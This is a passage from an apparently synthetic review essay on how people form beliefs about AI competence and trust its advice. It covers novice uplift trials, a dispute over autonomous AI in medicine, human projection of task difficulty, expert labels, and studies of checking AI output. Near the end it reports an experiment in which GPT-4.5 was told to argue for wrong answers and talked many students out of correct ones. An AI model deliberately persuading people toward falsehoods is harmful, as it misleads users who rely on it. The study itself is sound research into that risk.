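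Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. So the trial rules out that a mid-2025 model could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't show that the models were useless.

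Beginners gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On some tests they did about as well as human experts or better, although AI made no clear difference on a set of long virology questions. Someone answering a question on a screen can often pass on what the model wrote. In a laboratory they also have to pipette accurately and notice when their cells are dying, which a model that only exchanges messages can't do for them.

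The laboratory and medical trials both tested AI with people who lacked the relevant training. A doctor or an experienced biologist might get much more from the same model, because they would know what to tell it and which of its suggestions to ignore. Newer models might also help beginners more than the tested ones did. We couldn't tell whether they do from a better exam score, because the models in the medical trial could already answer most of the questions correctly.

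### The dispute over AI and doctors

In August 2026 this became a public argument about the whole medical profession, when the journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, an opinion essay co-written by Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health adviser. Its answer was "quite possibly", at least in some parts of health care, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). The essay drew on existing evidence and reported no new trial comparing AI with doctors.

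Emanuel and his co-authors argued that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, including gathering information from patients. They predicted that superior autonomous AI would probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). They also suggested that keeping a human in the loop could make care worse. If an AI working alone is consistently better than a doctor, the doctor may do more harm than good by overruling it.

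Some of the evidence comes from real patients. According to Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes in a 2023 randomized trial who adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care from a physician. Even an AI from 2023 could evidently improve care when the task was narrow and the patient didn't have to work out what to ask. But adjusting one drug is a small part of a doctor's job, and we can infer little from this result about how well AI would help a patient who arrives with an unexplained symptom.

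The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasize that AI should support a doctor's judgement. Its chief executive, John Whyte, replied to the essay that he did not think "simply performing a diagnostic test" counts as practising medicine, according to Advisory Board (2026). Medical Economics' *What physicians need to know about the AMA's new AI framework* (2026) describes a list of "five enduring responsibilities for physicians" that the AMA worked on with the Digital Medicine Society, built around trust, judgement and ethical conduct.

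Whyte is right that medicine involves more than diagnosis, but that doesn't answer the essay's main point. If an AI makes a particular diagnosis more accurately than doctors do, patients lose something when a doctor makes it instead. The AMA also represents doctors, whose work is at stake. However, Emanuel and his co-authors were forecasting what AI will do in particular workflows, and outperforming doctors on separate tasks doesn't show that it could take responsibility for a patient from the first complaint to the end of treatment. In the psychiatric simulation, for example, the models could be more rigorous than experts in diagnosis and still be worse at the interview on which a diagnosis depends.

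The two sides could agree on nearly all the measurements and still disagree about what doctors are for. The phrase "better than doctors" hides that disagreement, just as "PhD-level" hides the difference between calculating an answer and finding a question.

### Which parts of a job the studies cover

| Evidence | What people supply | What the AI does | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of open problems | A conjecture, and sometimes guidance | Finds a proof or a crucial step | Choosing the question and explaining the proof |
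| Chandra and colleagues | A well-defined physics problem | Calculates the answer | Finding a question worth calculating |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A research problem, usually with a way to measure progress | Chooses and interprets experiments | Choosing the problem |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Complete instructions and files | Produces a document, spreadsheet or similar | Working out what the client needs and revising the work |
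| Mazeika and colleagues | A client's brief and files | Produces designs, video, audio or software | The same, plus most office work |
| Bean and colleagues; Hong and colleagues | Questions from untrained people | Gives advice | How much it would help a professional |

Nobody in any study in the table had to keep a client for years, refuse an improper request from an employer, or face the consequences of a mistake, all of which are part of professional work. The studies can therefore support the claim that an AI does certain kinds of work as well as a professional, but not that people can trust it as they would trust a professional.

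Even for the work they do cover, the results can't sensibly be averaged into one grade. A physicist who could solve 49 of those 50 problems would know more specialties than any living person. We would expect her to learn the routine parts of an office job within weeks, and to notice if the picture she was sending a client didn't match the model behind it. No degree or job title describes somebody who can solve the problems but can't reliably do the office work or catch the mismatch, because universities and employers have never needed one.

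## What do people infer about an AI from one impressive result?

If a colleague can solve a research problem in physics, you would expect her to manage the arithmetic on an expenses form. People who can do hard things can usually do easier ones too, so we can infer a lot about a person from one impressive result. Suppose a manager thinks a new analyst is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong analysts solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak analysts solve 80% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones.

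| What the manager sees (invented example) | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Chance that the analyst is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Fails an easy problem | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | 31% |

A success is stronger evidence of ability when the problem was hard, and a failure is stronger evidence against it when the problem was easy. The manager would be wrong to use this table for an AI if the problems that are hard for people aren't the ones that are hard for the AI.

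Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people reason about AI in much this way. They call it human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI. They write the difficulty that a person imagines a task has for an AI as

δ̃_A = λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A

Here δ_H is the task's difficulty for people, δ_A is its actual difficulty for the AI, and λ is how much a person projects human difficulty onto the AI. Someone with a λ of 1 judges how hard the task is for the AI entirely by how hard it is for people, and someone with a λ of 0 judges its difficulty for the AI correctly.

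### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans differed from their difficulty for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems, ranging from fourth grade to high school level, from an international school test. They gave the problems to adults online and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. Then they gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

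Overall, ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the people. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, which none of the human test-takers did. How hard people found a problem predicted almost nothing about whether ChatGPT would solve it.

The researchers asked 911 participants to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Everyone tried the problems first and could earn a small bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the first group expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, while the second group expected a person to solve 85% and 30%. ChatGPT actually solved about 80% at every level of difficulty, so people overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

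Participants' expectations fell only about half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for people. This may be because they thought machines are good at mathematics, rather than because they projected human difficulty only partly. Among the participants most optimistic about other people, expectations for people fell with difficulty at nearly the same rate as expectations for ChatGPT.

The next part of the experiment most resembles a company announcing one striking result. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, then revised their estimate. By Dreyfuss and Raux's figures, a success on a problem that 87% of people got wrong raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one that only 7% got wrong. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a failure on a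 hard one. In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux said that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

### Handing over all the work

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second experiment on delegation, where wrong beliefs can affect people's decisions. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, 30 with a blue border and 30 with a green one. For each problem, they chose either a random person or an AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. The blue problems were at grade-school level and the green ones at high-school level. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each.

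With 100 problems of each kind, there are four ways to divide the work:

| Who does what | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Share of all 200 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 78 | 23 | 50.5% |
| AI does everything | 66 | 66 | 66% |
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 78 | 66 | 72% |
| AI does the easy ones, people the hard ones | 66 | 23 | 44.5% |

The best arrangement here may feel backwards, because it gives the AI the difficult jobs and leaves the simple ones to staff. A cautious office would probably do the opposite, which gives the worst result of all. Giving the AI every job falls 6 percentage points short of the best result, compared with 21.5 for giving it none.

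That ranking depends on how much of the work is easy. If 90% of the problems were easy, people alone would solve 72.5% of them, the AI alone would still solve 66%, and the best split would solve 76.8%. When more than about 78% of the problems are easy, the AI alone does worse than people alone. The calculation also weights all errors equally, although a customer may forgive a wrong answer to a hard question more readily than a mistake on an invoice.

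In theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI can never settle on the best split of tasks between the AI and people. If they see the AI beat people on the hard problems, they conclude that it has more ability, expect it to win on the easy ones too, and use it for everything. If they decide that it has less ability than people, they stop using it and learn nothing more about it. Dreyfuss and Raux also show in their model that, as an AI improves, such a person adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

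The researchers expected people to project less onto an AI that seemed less human. They introduced it to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 saw the same AI as a "black box", with no reference to humans. After the 60 problems, everyone chose once who should solve ten more of each kind. In the "Morgan" group, 34% gave the AI all of them, compared with 15% in the "black box" group. The share who chose the best split was 55% with "Morgan" and 73% with the "black box".

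The 34% doesn't measure how often people delegate too much at work, because the researchers chose the success rates to make full delegation as tempting as possible. The "black box" description also made people less optimistic about the AI from the start, which accounts for some of the difference but apparently not all of it.

The improvement in choosing the best split is less certain. In an earlier round with 309 participants, people also delegated everything to the "black box" less often, but they did not choose the best split more often. Many of them seem to have misjudged which colour was harder for people. The improvement appeared only in the second round, when participants were told that one set was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. So a less human presentation may help mainly when users already know which tasks people find hard.

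### When a strange mistake costs too much trust

Projection can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches a parent's question to a library of answers that people have checked, so when it goes wrong, it usually gives good advice on a different question.

Some of these mix-ups look more sensible than others. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, and one answer covers where in the car to install the seat while another covers the best brand of baby food. A hurried person might have misread the question the first way, but the second is much stranger. The researchers searched real conversations for pairs like this, in which two users had asked the same thing in different words. Other parents rated the two answers as equally useless, but rated the one about installation as a far more reasonable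 misunderstanding.

They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the reasonable mistakes and half saw the strange ones. Confidence in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further among those who saw the strange mistakes, and trust fell 75% further. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot link was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, but those are only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is the stronger evidence.

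Both groups judged the same chatbot, and users found most of its answers very useful. A person who confused car seats with baby food would probably give poor advice on other subjects too, but a program that matches questions by their wording can make this mistake and still be right about nearly everything else.

Dreyfuss and Raux allow that projection may be rational. Most users know very little about how an AI works, so how a person would do is a natural starting point. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid these errors, but might take so long to learn that they missed much of the benefit of AI. Whether projection is worthwhile depends on how closely a task's difficulty for the AI matches its difficulty for people.

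### From one question to another

A label like "PhD-level" invites conclusions about many subjects, not just school mathematics. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate.

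For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about whether it could answer the other. They thought its answer about a television comedy, for example, had no bearing on whether it could do arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. When asked to explain their thinking, some participants gave reasons consistent with projection. One wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

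These conclusions were often wrong. For example, people who saw a model correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, but Llama-2, a model from 2023, got the first right and the second wrong. In a small follow-up with chemistry and logic questions, participants who were confident that a question would be answered correctly were right more often when a person was answering than when an AI was.

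Vafa and colleagues use this to question how we compare AI models on benchmarks. Users choose what to ask, and they choose partly by what they think the model can do. The researchers define a model's performance on the questions people choose as

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

For each question x, t is 1 if model f answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of the user's questions that x makes up. An ordinary benchmark replaces h with shares that are the same for every model. Here h depends on the model, so a model can answer more questions correctly than its rival and still score lower.

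In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three types of question. If the user has ten questions of each type, the second model gets 20 of 30 right, or 67%. That is still ten more correct answers than the first model gives, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the ten wrong answers do.

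To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them with the formula

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

In this formula, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is how confident people would be that the model was right. A model scores higher when people are confident in its correct answers and doubt its wrong ones, and α sets how much weight the wrong answers get. When correct and wrong answers had equal weight, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When α was 99, which suits a user who gives the model a question only if they are at least 99% sure it will answer correctly, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored 0.392.

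This evidence is weaker than it seems. The difference is small, nobody in the study delegated anything, and the researchers estimated people's confidence with a program trained on the survey answers. They also divided each model's score by the highest it could have reached. With α at 99, the result depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model when it is wrong, and hardly at all on how often it is wrong. The study suggests that GPT-4's mistakes were slightly harder to anticipate than a weaker model's, but it doesn't show that a careful user would have been safer with Alpaca.

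### One general ability

People also seem to expect an AI's abilities to be more closely correlated than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. On average, participants who never learned the real scores estimated that the AI scored 3.0 points higher than they did, and that another person scored only 0.8 points higher.

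The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the people in each subject. After 16 rounds of feedback, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They found that participants recognised different strengths in different subjects, for AI as well as people. But participants treated being good at one subject as a much stronger sign of being good at the others for an AI than for a person. The actual scores of the AI systems and the people showed similar patterns across subjects, so the results didn't justify this difference. Someone with this expectation who hears that an AI has done well in physics would be especially likely to assume that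 it is good at law.

This is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't change anyone's mind. One trivia answer is weak evidence about another subject, but a score on 12 questions gives people an impression of overall ability that they can apply to the next subject.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much of such an impression people carry over from one task to another. Its 240 participants used what looked like one AI assistant for three jobs: checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. In each of ten rounds per job, participants either let the AI answer or answered themselves, and then saw the correct answer.

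For every 10 points more accurate participants thought the AI was at the end of one job, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Someone who finished a job believing the AI was 80% accurate would therefore start the next with an estimate about 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished at 40%. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a bias, because a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. If a product does one thing well, that is some reason to expect it to do other things well, and the participants couldn't have known that the researchers had set the accuracy of each job separately.

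Participants also learned slowly, typically making only about half the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 50% and gives it as much weight as four earlier answers. One correct answer should raise that belief to 60%, but a typical participant would raise it only to about 55%. A misleading first impression could therefore last through quite a few contrary results.

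Participants delegated more to the AI when they thought it was accurate, and less when they were confident in their own ability. Biswas and colleagues found that belief in the AI's accuracy had the larger effect, so a user who overestimates the AI might hand over work even in a subject they know well.

### Would people make the same mistakes with today's AI?

The best-known case of professionals relying on AI for the wrong task is already a few years old. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in a 2023 working paper, in which 758 management consultants did realistic business tasks with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological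 Frontier* (2026).

The researchers had designed another task that GPT-4 would get wrong, in which consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4. The result fits human projection, since consultants who had seen GPT-4 do well on one business task might expect it to do well on another. But they may simply have accepted a persuasive answer without checking it.

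Nearly all the AI systems in these studies are now several generations old. Human projection misleads people only when the problems that are hard for an AI differ from those that are hard for people. A 2026 model would presumably solve almost all of the 414 school problems, including the easy ones that ChatGPT 3.5 got wrong, so people would now usually be right to assume that a model that can solve the hardest of them can also solve the easiest.

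There are also signs that how hard a task is for people can be related to how hard it is for AI. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports this similarity in decisions about moderating online content, for models including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to predict how long tasks take people from how well AI models do on them, which could only work if the two were related.

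The connection is much weaker across different kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, excelled at physics but did worse than its predecessor on office tasks. A user who assumes that an AI can make their slides because it can do research physics is making a larger leap than anyone in the school mathematics experiment, and little evidence from 2026 supports it.

Users may have changed as well as models. Many participants in 2023 had hardly used a chatbot, and people might learn its peculiarities with practice. One recent experiment suggests that they don't learn them quickly. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), people made choices about matters such as risk, patience and generosity, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals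 also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

These questions were about preferences and had no correct answers, so the study doesn't show that experienced users misjudge an AI's skill. But better AI may not solve the problem. In He and colleagues' mathematical model, some users can end up worse off when an AI's choices come closer to what people want, because those users then delegate more than the improvement justifies.

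None of these studies tested the effect of a credential label such as "PhD-level". The researchers introduced the AI as ChatGPT, "Morgan", a "black box" or simply an AI system. Projection suggests that "PhD-level" might raise people's expectations of the AI in general, because it implies success at something people find very hard. The label also describes the AI as if it were a person, which made people in the "Morgan" experiment more likely to hand everything over to the AI. Experiments that change only the label are needed to show whether it has either effect.

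## Does calling an AI an expert make people trust it more?

An impressive label can make people more eager to try an AI, but there is much less evidence that it makes them rely on the AI's answers. Researchers study this by keeping the system or its advice the same and changing only the description. Most ask people how much they trust the AI or whether they would follow its advice. Only a few record what people do, and those results don't always match what people say.

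The descriptions they test also differ. "Approved by a regulator" gives people some information about a product, while writing that a program "thinks" mostly makes it sound more human, and "PhD-level" does both.

### Before and after using the AI

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), people planned a holiday with what they thought was a chatbot. A trained customer-support worker typed the replies, so the "AI" performed as well as a person. The workers didn't know how the researchers had described the bot to each participant. Four groups read that it was modelled on either a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". A fifth group got no description.

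The main experiment had 140 participants, after the researchers excluded 13 who suspected they were talking to a human. Before the conversation, participants rated how easy and useful they expected the bot to be on a five-point scale. Those who had read one of the two professional descriptions averaged 3.10, and those who had read "toddler" or "teenager" averaged 2.41. People with no description averaged 2.99, close to the professional average, so the labels mainly lowered expectations.

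After the conversation, the order reversed. People who had expected a toddler or teenager rated the bot's usability at 4.02, compared with 3.58 among those who had expected a professional. They were also more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations). Khadpe and colleagues think people judged the bot against their expectations. Booking the right flights would impress someone who expected a toddler but seem only adequate to someone who expected a travel executive.

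In a separate experiment, people were more inclined to try the system when it was described as competent. A company that wants new users therefore has a reason to advertise its system as an expert, even if some of those users later feel let down.

All of these are intentions stated after a single short task. The task was also easy to judge, since any traveller can see whether a hotel has a spa. People who ask for medical or legal advice may never find out that the answer was worse than the label led them to expect, so they might never feel the disappointment that lowered the ratings in this experiment.

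### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) directly tested the effect of a professional title. The researchers showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which someone asked for health advice, for example about chest discomfort or eating eggs when you have high cholesterol. One group read that the advice came from a licensed nurse, another from an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, and a third from ChatGPT. The researchers described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool not built for clinical use, a description that should have favoured the AI nurse.

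Calling the AI a nurse didn't make participants trust its advice more. On a five-point scale of credibility, the human nurse's advice averaged 3.53, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13, and chance could explain the difference between the two AIs. The results were similar when participants said whether the patient should take the advice. They also rated the human nurse 0.58 standard deviations more competent than the AI nurse.

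The title may still have had some effect. Landrum and colleagues point out that people already know ChatGPT, while nobody had heard of this AI nurse. That familiarity could have cancelled out any benefit from the title. To find out, someone would have to compare the AI nurse with an equally unfamiliar "AI assistant".

Whether the advice matched common sense affected participants' credibility ratings about as much as who gave it. All the advice was accurate, but expected advice averaged 3.46 for credibility and surprising advice averaged 3.12. The gap was larger for chest pain than for diet. It was much the same for all three sources, so neither a real nursing license nor an AI's job title reduced it.

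The more sceptical participants were of doctors and medicine, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and there was no such link for ChatGPT. This analysis was exploratory, but it raises the odd possibility that a medical title improves people's opinion of an AI most when they distrust human medical professionals.

There is also some evidence that claims about ability affect trust. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) describes an experiment by Kollerup and colleagues in which short texts changed how able and honest an AI dermatologist seemed. People's stated trust changed too, although the medical information stayed the same.

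### Claims about approval and accuracy

Regulatory approval resembles a professional license more than a job title does, because a public authority grants it. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect on 340 US adults who had recently seen a doctor. They read labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that used AI to detect an irregular heartbeat.

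Participants first chose between pairs of labels. Mentioning regulatory approval made people 19 percentage points more likely to trust a device over its rival, and high rather than low accuracy made them 17 points more likely. An endorsement from medical experts made them only 7 points more likely.

Participants then rated some labels one at a time. The approval label increased their intention to use the device (odds ratio 1.73), as did the high-accuracy label (1.59). If half would otherwise have said they were likely to use it, these ratios would raise that share to about 63% and 61%, respectively. The approval label also made people less inclined to seek a second opinion (odds ratio 0.63), which would reduce a share of 50% to 39%. But it had no statistically significant effect on whether they agreed that they would trust the device's results.

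Zhu and colleagues measured only what people said about a hypothetical medical device. The participants' trust may still have been reasonable, since approval and accuracy are good reasons to prefer a device. Approval also had nearly twice as much effect on trust among people who were better at reading health information. The label "PhD-level" is more of a problem because it can sound like an official qualification, but a company can use it without any authority's approval.

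People also seem to give more weight to an AI's performance than to its label. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) summarizes earlier research showing that telling people a system is accurate can increase their reliance on it, up to a point, but that seeing it give correct advice has a stronger effect.

### False labels on financial advice

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) came closest to separating the effect of a credential from the effect of the advice itself. The experiment used three versions of the advice for each of eight situations, such as repaying a debt. All three gave the same facts, figures and recommendation, but one had the impersonal style of an AI, one sounded like a professional planner and one read like a post on an online forum. The 285 US participants saw the advice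 with the correct label, a false label or no label. The labels were "AI Financial Assistant", "Certified Financial Planner" and "Online Community Forum".

Even without labels, participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of ten measures, by up to 0.60 standard deviations. An AI can therefore gain credibility just by writing like a professional, regardless of how it is labeled.

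The table shows how labels changed the ratings of advice written in the AI's style. Each figure is the difference, in standard deviations, from the rating of advice in the same style with no label.

| Rating of the AI-style advice | Correct "AI" label | False human label |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's situation | +0.40 | +0.42 |
| Overall quality | +0.31 | +0.42 |
| Would trust it | +0.14 | +0.28 |
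| Would follow it | +0.23 | +0.29 |

Only the two differences in fit and the false label's effect on quality were statistically significant. The false label appears to have made the advice look better, but the honest label did almost as well on fit. Some of the benefit may come from naming any source at all.

The false labels in the table include both the planner and the forum. Kapadia and colleagues also looked at the planner label separately and found that ratings of fit and quality were each 0.47 standard deviations higher with it. They treat this result as descriptive, not as firm evidence of cause and effect. The study gives some support to the idea that an expert label makes AI advice seem better. It doesn't show that the label makes people more willing to act on the advice, and participants had no money at stake.

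### Human-like wording

Critics of AI marketing, including Emily Bender, often object to language that makes software sound like a person. Bender co-wrote *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment where such language made no overall difference to trust.

The 954 participants chose between pairs of fictional products, such as two legal advice systems or two health apps. In each pair, one description used human-like language, saying, for example, that the software "knows" or "decides", and the other used plainer terms. When choosing which product they would trust for their own use, participants picked the one described in human-like language 51% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

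Human-like wording did help personal assistants in both rounds of the study, even though the second round used a different kind of human-like wording for them. It didn't help most other products, so the effect may depend on what the product is for. Participants also had to choose one product from each pair, and some explained that they distrusted both and had picked the less dangerous one. This design would have missed any increase in trust that was too small to change which product they chose.

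*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts and asked people for their opinions before and after reading. Participants read seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared 13 opinions, including whether people would prefer an AI to a human doctor in the future. For 12 of them, the evidence favoured little or no effect from the wording.

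This null result is fairly convincing because the same method could detect changes in opinion. Of the 815 participants, 97 instead read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and they came away with a more negative view of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. What a text claimed about AI seemed to matter more than whether it described AI in human-like terms. But the study didn't measure trust in any particular answer, and reading such language for years could still have an effect.

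The clearest evidence about behaviour comes from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), for which Chen, Kim and colleagues made short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. In the first experiment, with 470 people, the companion video made viewers more likely to believe that the models had mental abilities such as intentions, but it didn't make them more trusting. Their trust in the models' output averaged 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.77 among people who saw the tool video.

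In the second experiment, 604 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video. Chance could explain these differences.

The one exception was when Theta contradicted itself, for example by saying that people could scuba dive at a sunken city and then that diving there was banned. People who had seen the machine video followed these inconsistent answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Describing an AI as a machine may help people notice a bad answer. But the quiz was low-stakes, and a patient deciding about treatment might behave differently.

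### An official voice that made people more careful

Wadhwa and colleagues found that community health workers in rural India deferred less to a chatbot that spoke with authority. The 61 workers in the study help families with matters such as vaccination and childbirth. The researchers created four chatbots that gave the same information in different voices. One was neutral, one cited what most local health workers did, one told stories about a named colleague, and one spoke for the health department.

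The workers preferred the chatbot that told stories in 53 of its 61 comparisons with the others, while the health department's chatbot won 11. Each worker then looked at four screenshots of advice, some correct and some wrong, and said whether she would follow it. In one case, a mother wanted to give birth in a health facility but her family objected. The correct advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop.

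The study's percentages work out to these totals:

| Chatbot's voice | Would follow correct advice | Would follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| What most colleagues do | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| Story about a colleague | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| Health department | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The workers accepted nearly all of the friendly chatbot's wrong advice and almost none of the official one's, but they were equally willing to accept correct advice from either. One worker said she had known the right answer, but "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared".

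The numbers are small, and a decision about a screenshot is only a rough guide to what a worker would do in a family's home. The workers' training may also explain the result. They had learned the health department's rules, so they could recognise a false statement about them, but they had no way to check a story about what a colleague had done. A member of the public who hears that an AI is "PhD-level" usually has no such training to check its answers against. The result may therefore reflect the workers' training more than the effect of authority, but it does show that an authoritative voice doesn't always make people less critical.

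### What this suggests about "PhD-level"

None of these experiments tested the labels "PhD-level", "expert-level" or "passed the licensing exam". The closest labels were the professional travel assistant, the AI nurse, the certified financial planner and the approved medical device, so any conclusion about the three phrases is an inference from these cases.

The null results for human-like wording are only a little reassuring, because "PhD-level" is also a claim about how good the program is. That makes it more like the accuracy figures on Zhu and colleagues' labels, which did change people's intentions, than like saying that software "thinks". Human projection could add to the effect.

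However, a label can't raise expectations much if they are already high. In 2020, people expected nearly as much from a chatbot with no description as from a "professional" one, and many people now have their own experience of AI. The phrase probably matters most to people who are new to a system, or who can't tell a good answer from a bad one in the subject they are asking about, and they would also find it hardest to notice that the label was misleading.

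Researchers could test this with a simple experiment. They could give everyone the same set of answers, some of them wrong, and tell one group that the AI was "PhD-level", another that it had scored 88% on a set of science questions, and a third nothing. If the phrase is useful, the first group should follow more of the correct answers than the other groups, but no more of the wrong ones. If it only raises trust, the first group should follow more of both.

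## How do these descriptions affect how closely people check an AI's work?

Most patients never check their surgeon's work, and few would know how. They don't need to check it, because examiners and supervisors already have, and because a careless surgeon can lose her license or be sued.

Calling an AI "expert-level" invites people to treat it like a human expert, although a high test score doesn't give it supervisors or a license it could lose. The label would do harm if it led people to check the AI's work less and miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

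The idea that calling an AI "expert-level" makes people check its work less is still mostly an inference. The nearest evidence is Zhu and colleagues' finding that regulatory approval made people less inclined to seek a second opinion, but approval, unlike the "expert-level" label, is a good reason to check less. Calling an AI a nurse didn't make people trust its advice more. Researchers know much more about whether people catch an AI's errors, and people often miss them even when nobody has called the AI an expert.

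### Four wrong answers in a row

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 tricky questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In most of the experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, and the researchers had told it which answer to argue for, right or wrong.

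In the third of four experiments, the AI argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it argued for a wrong answer with every student, on a question the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about (95% on average). The table shows how many students then gave up their correct answer.

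| The AI's record in the first four conversations | Students who learned the right answer each time | Students who got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

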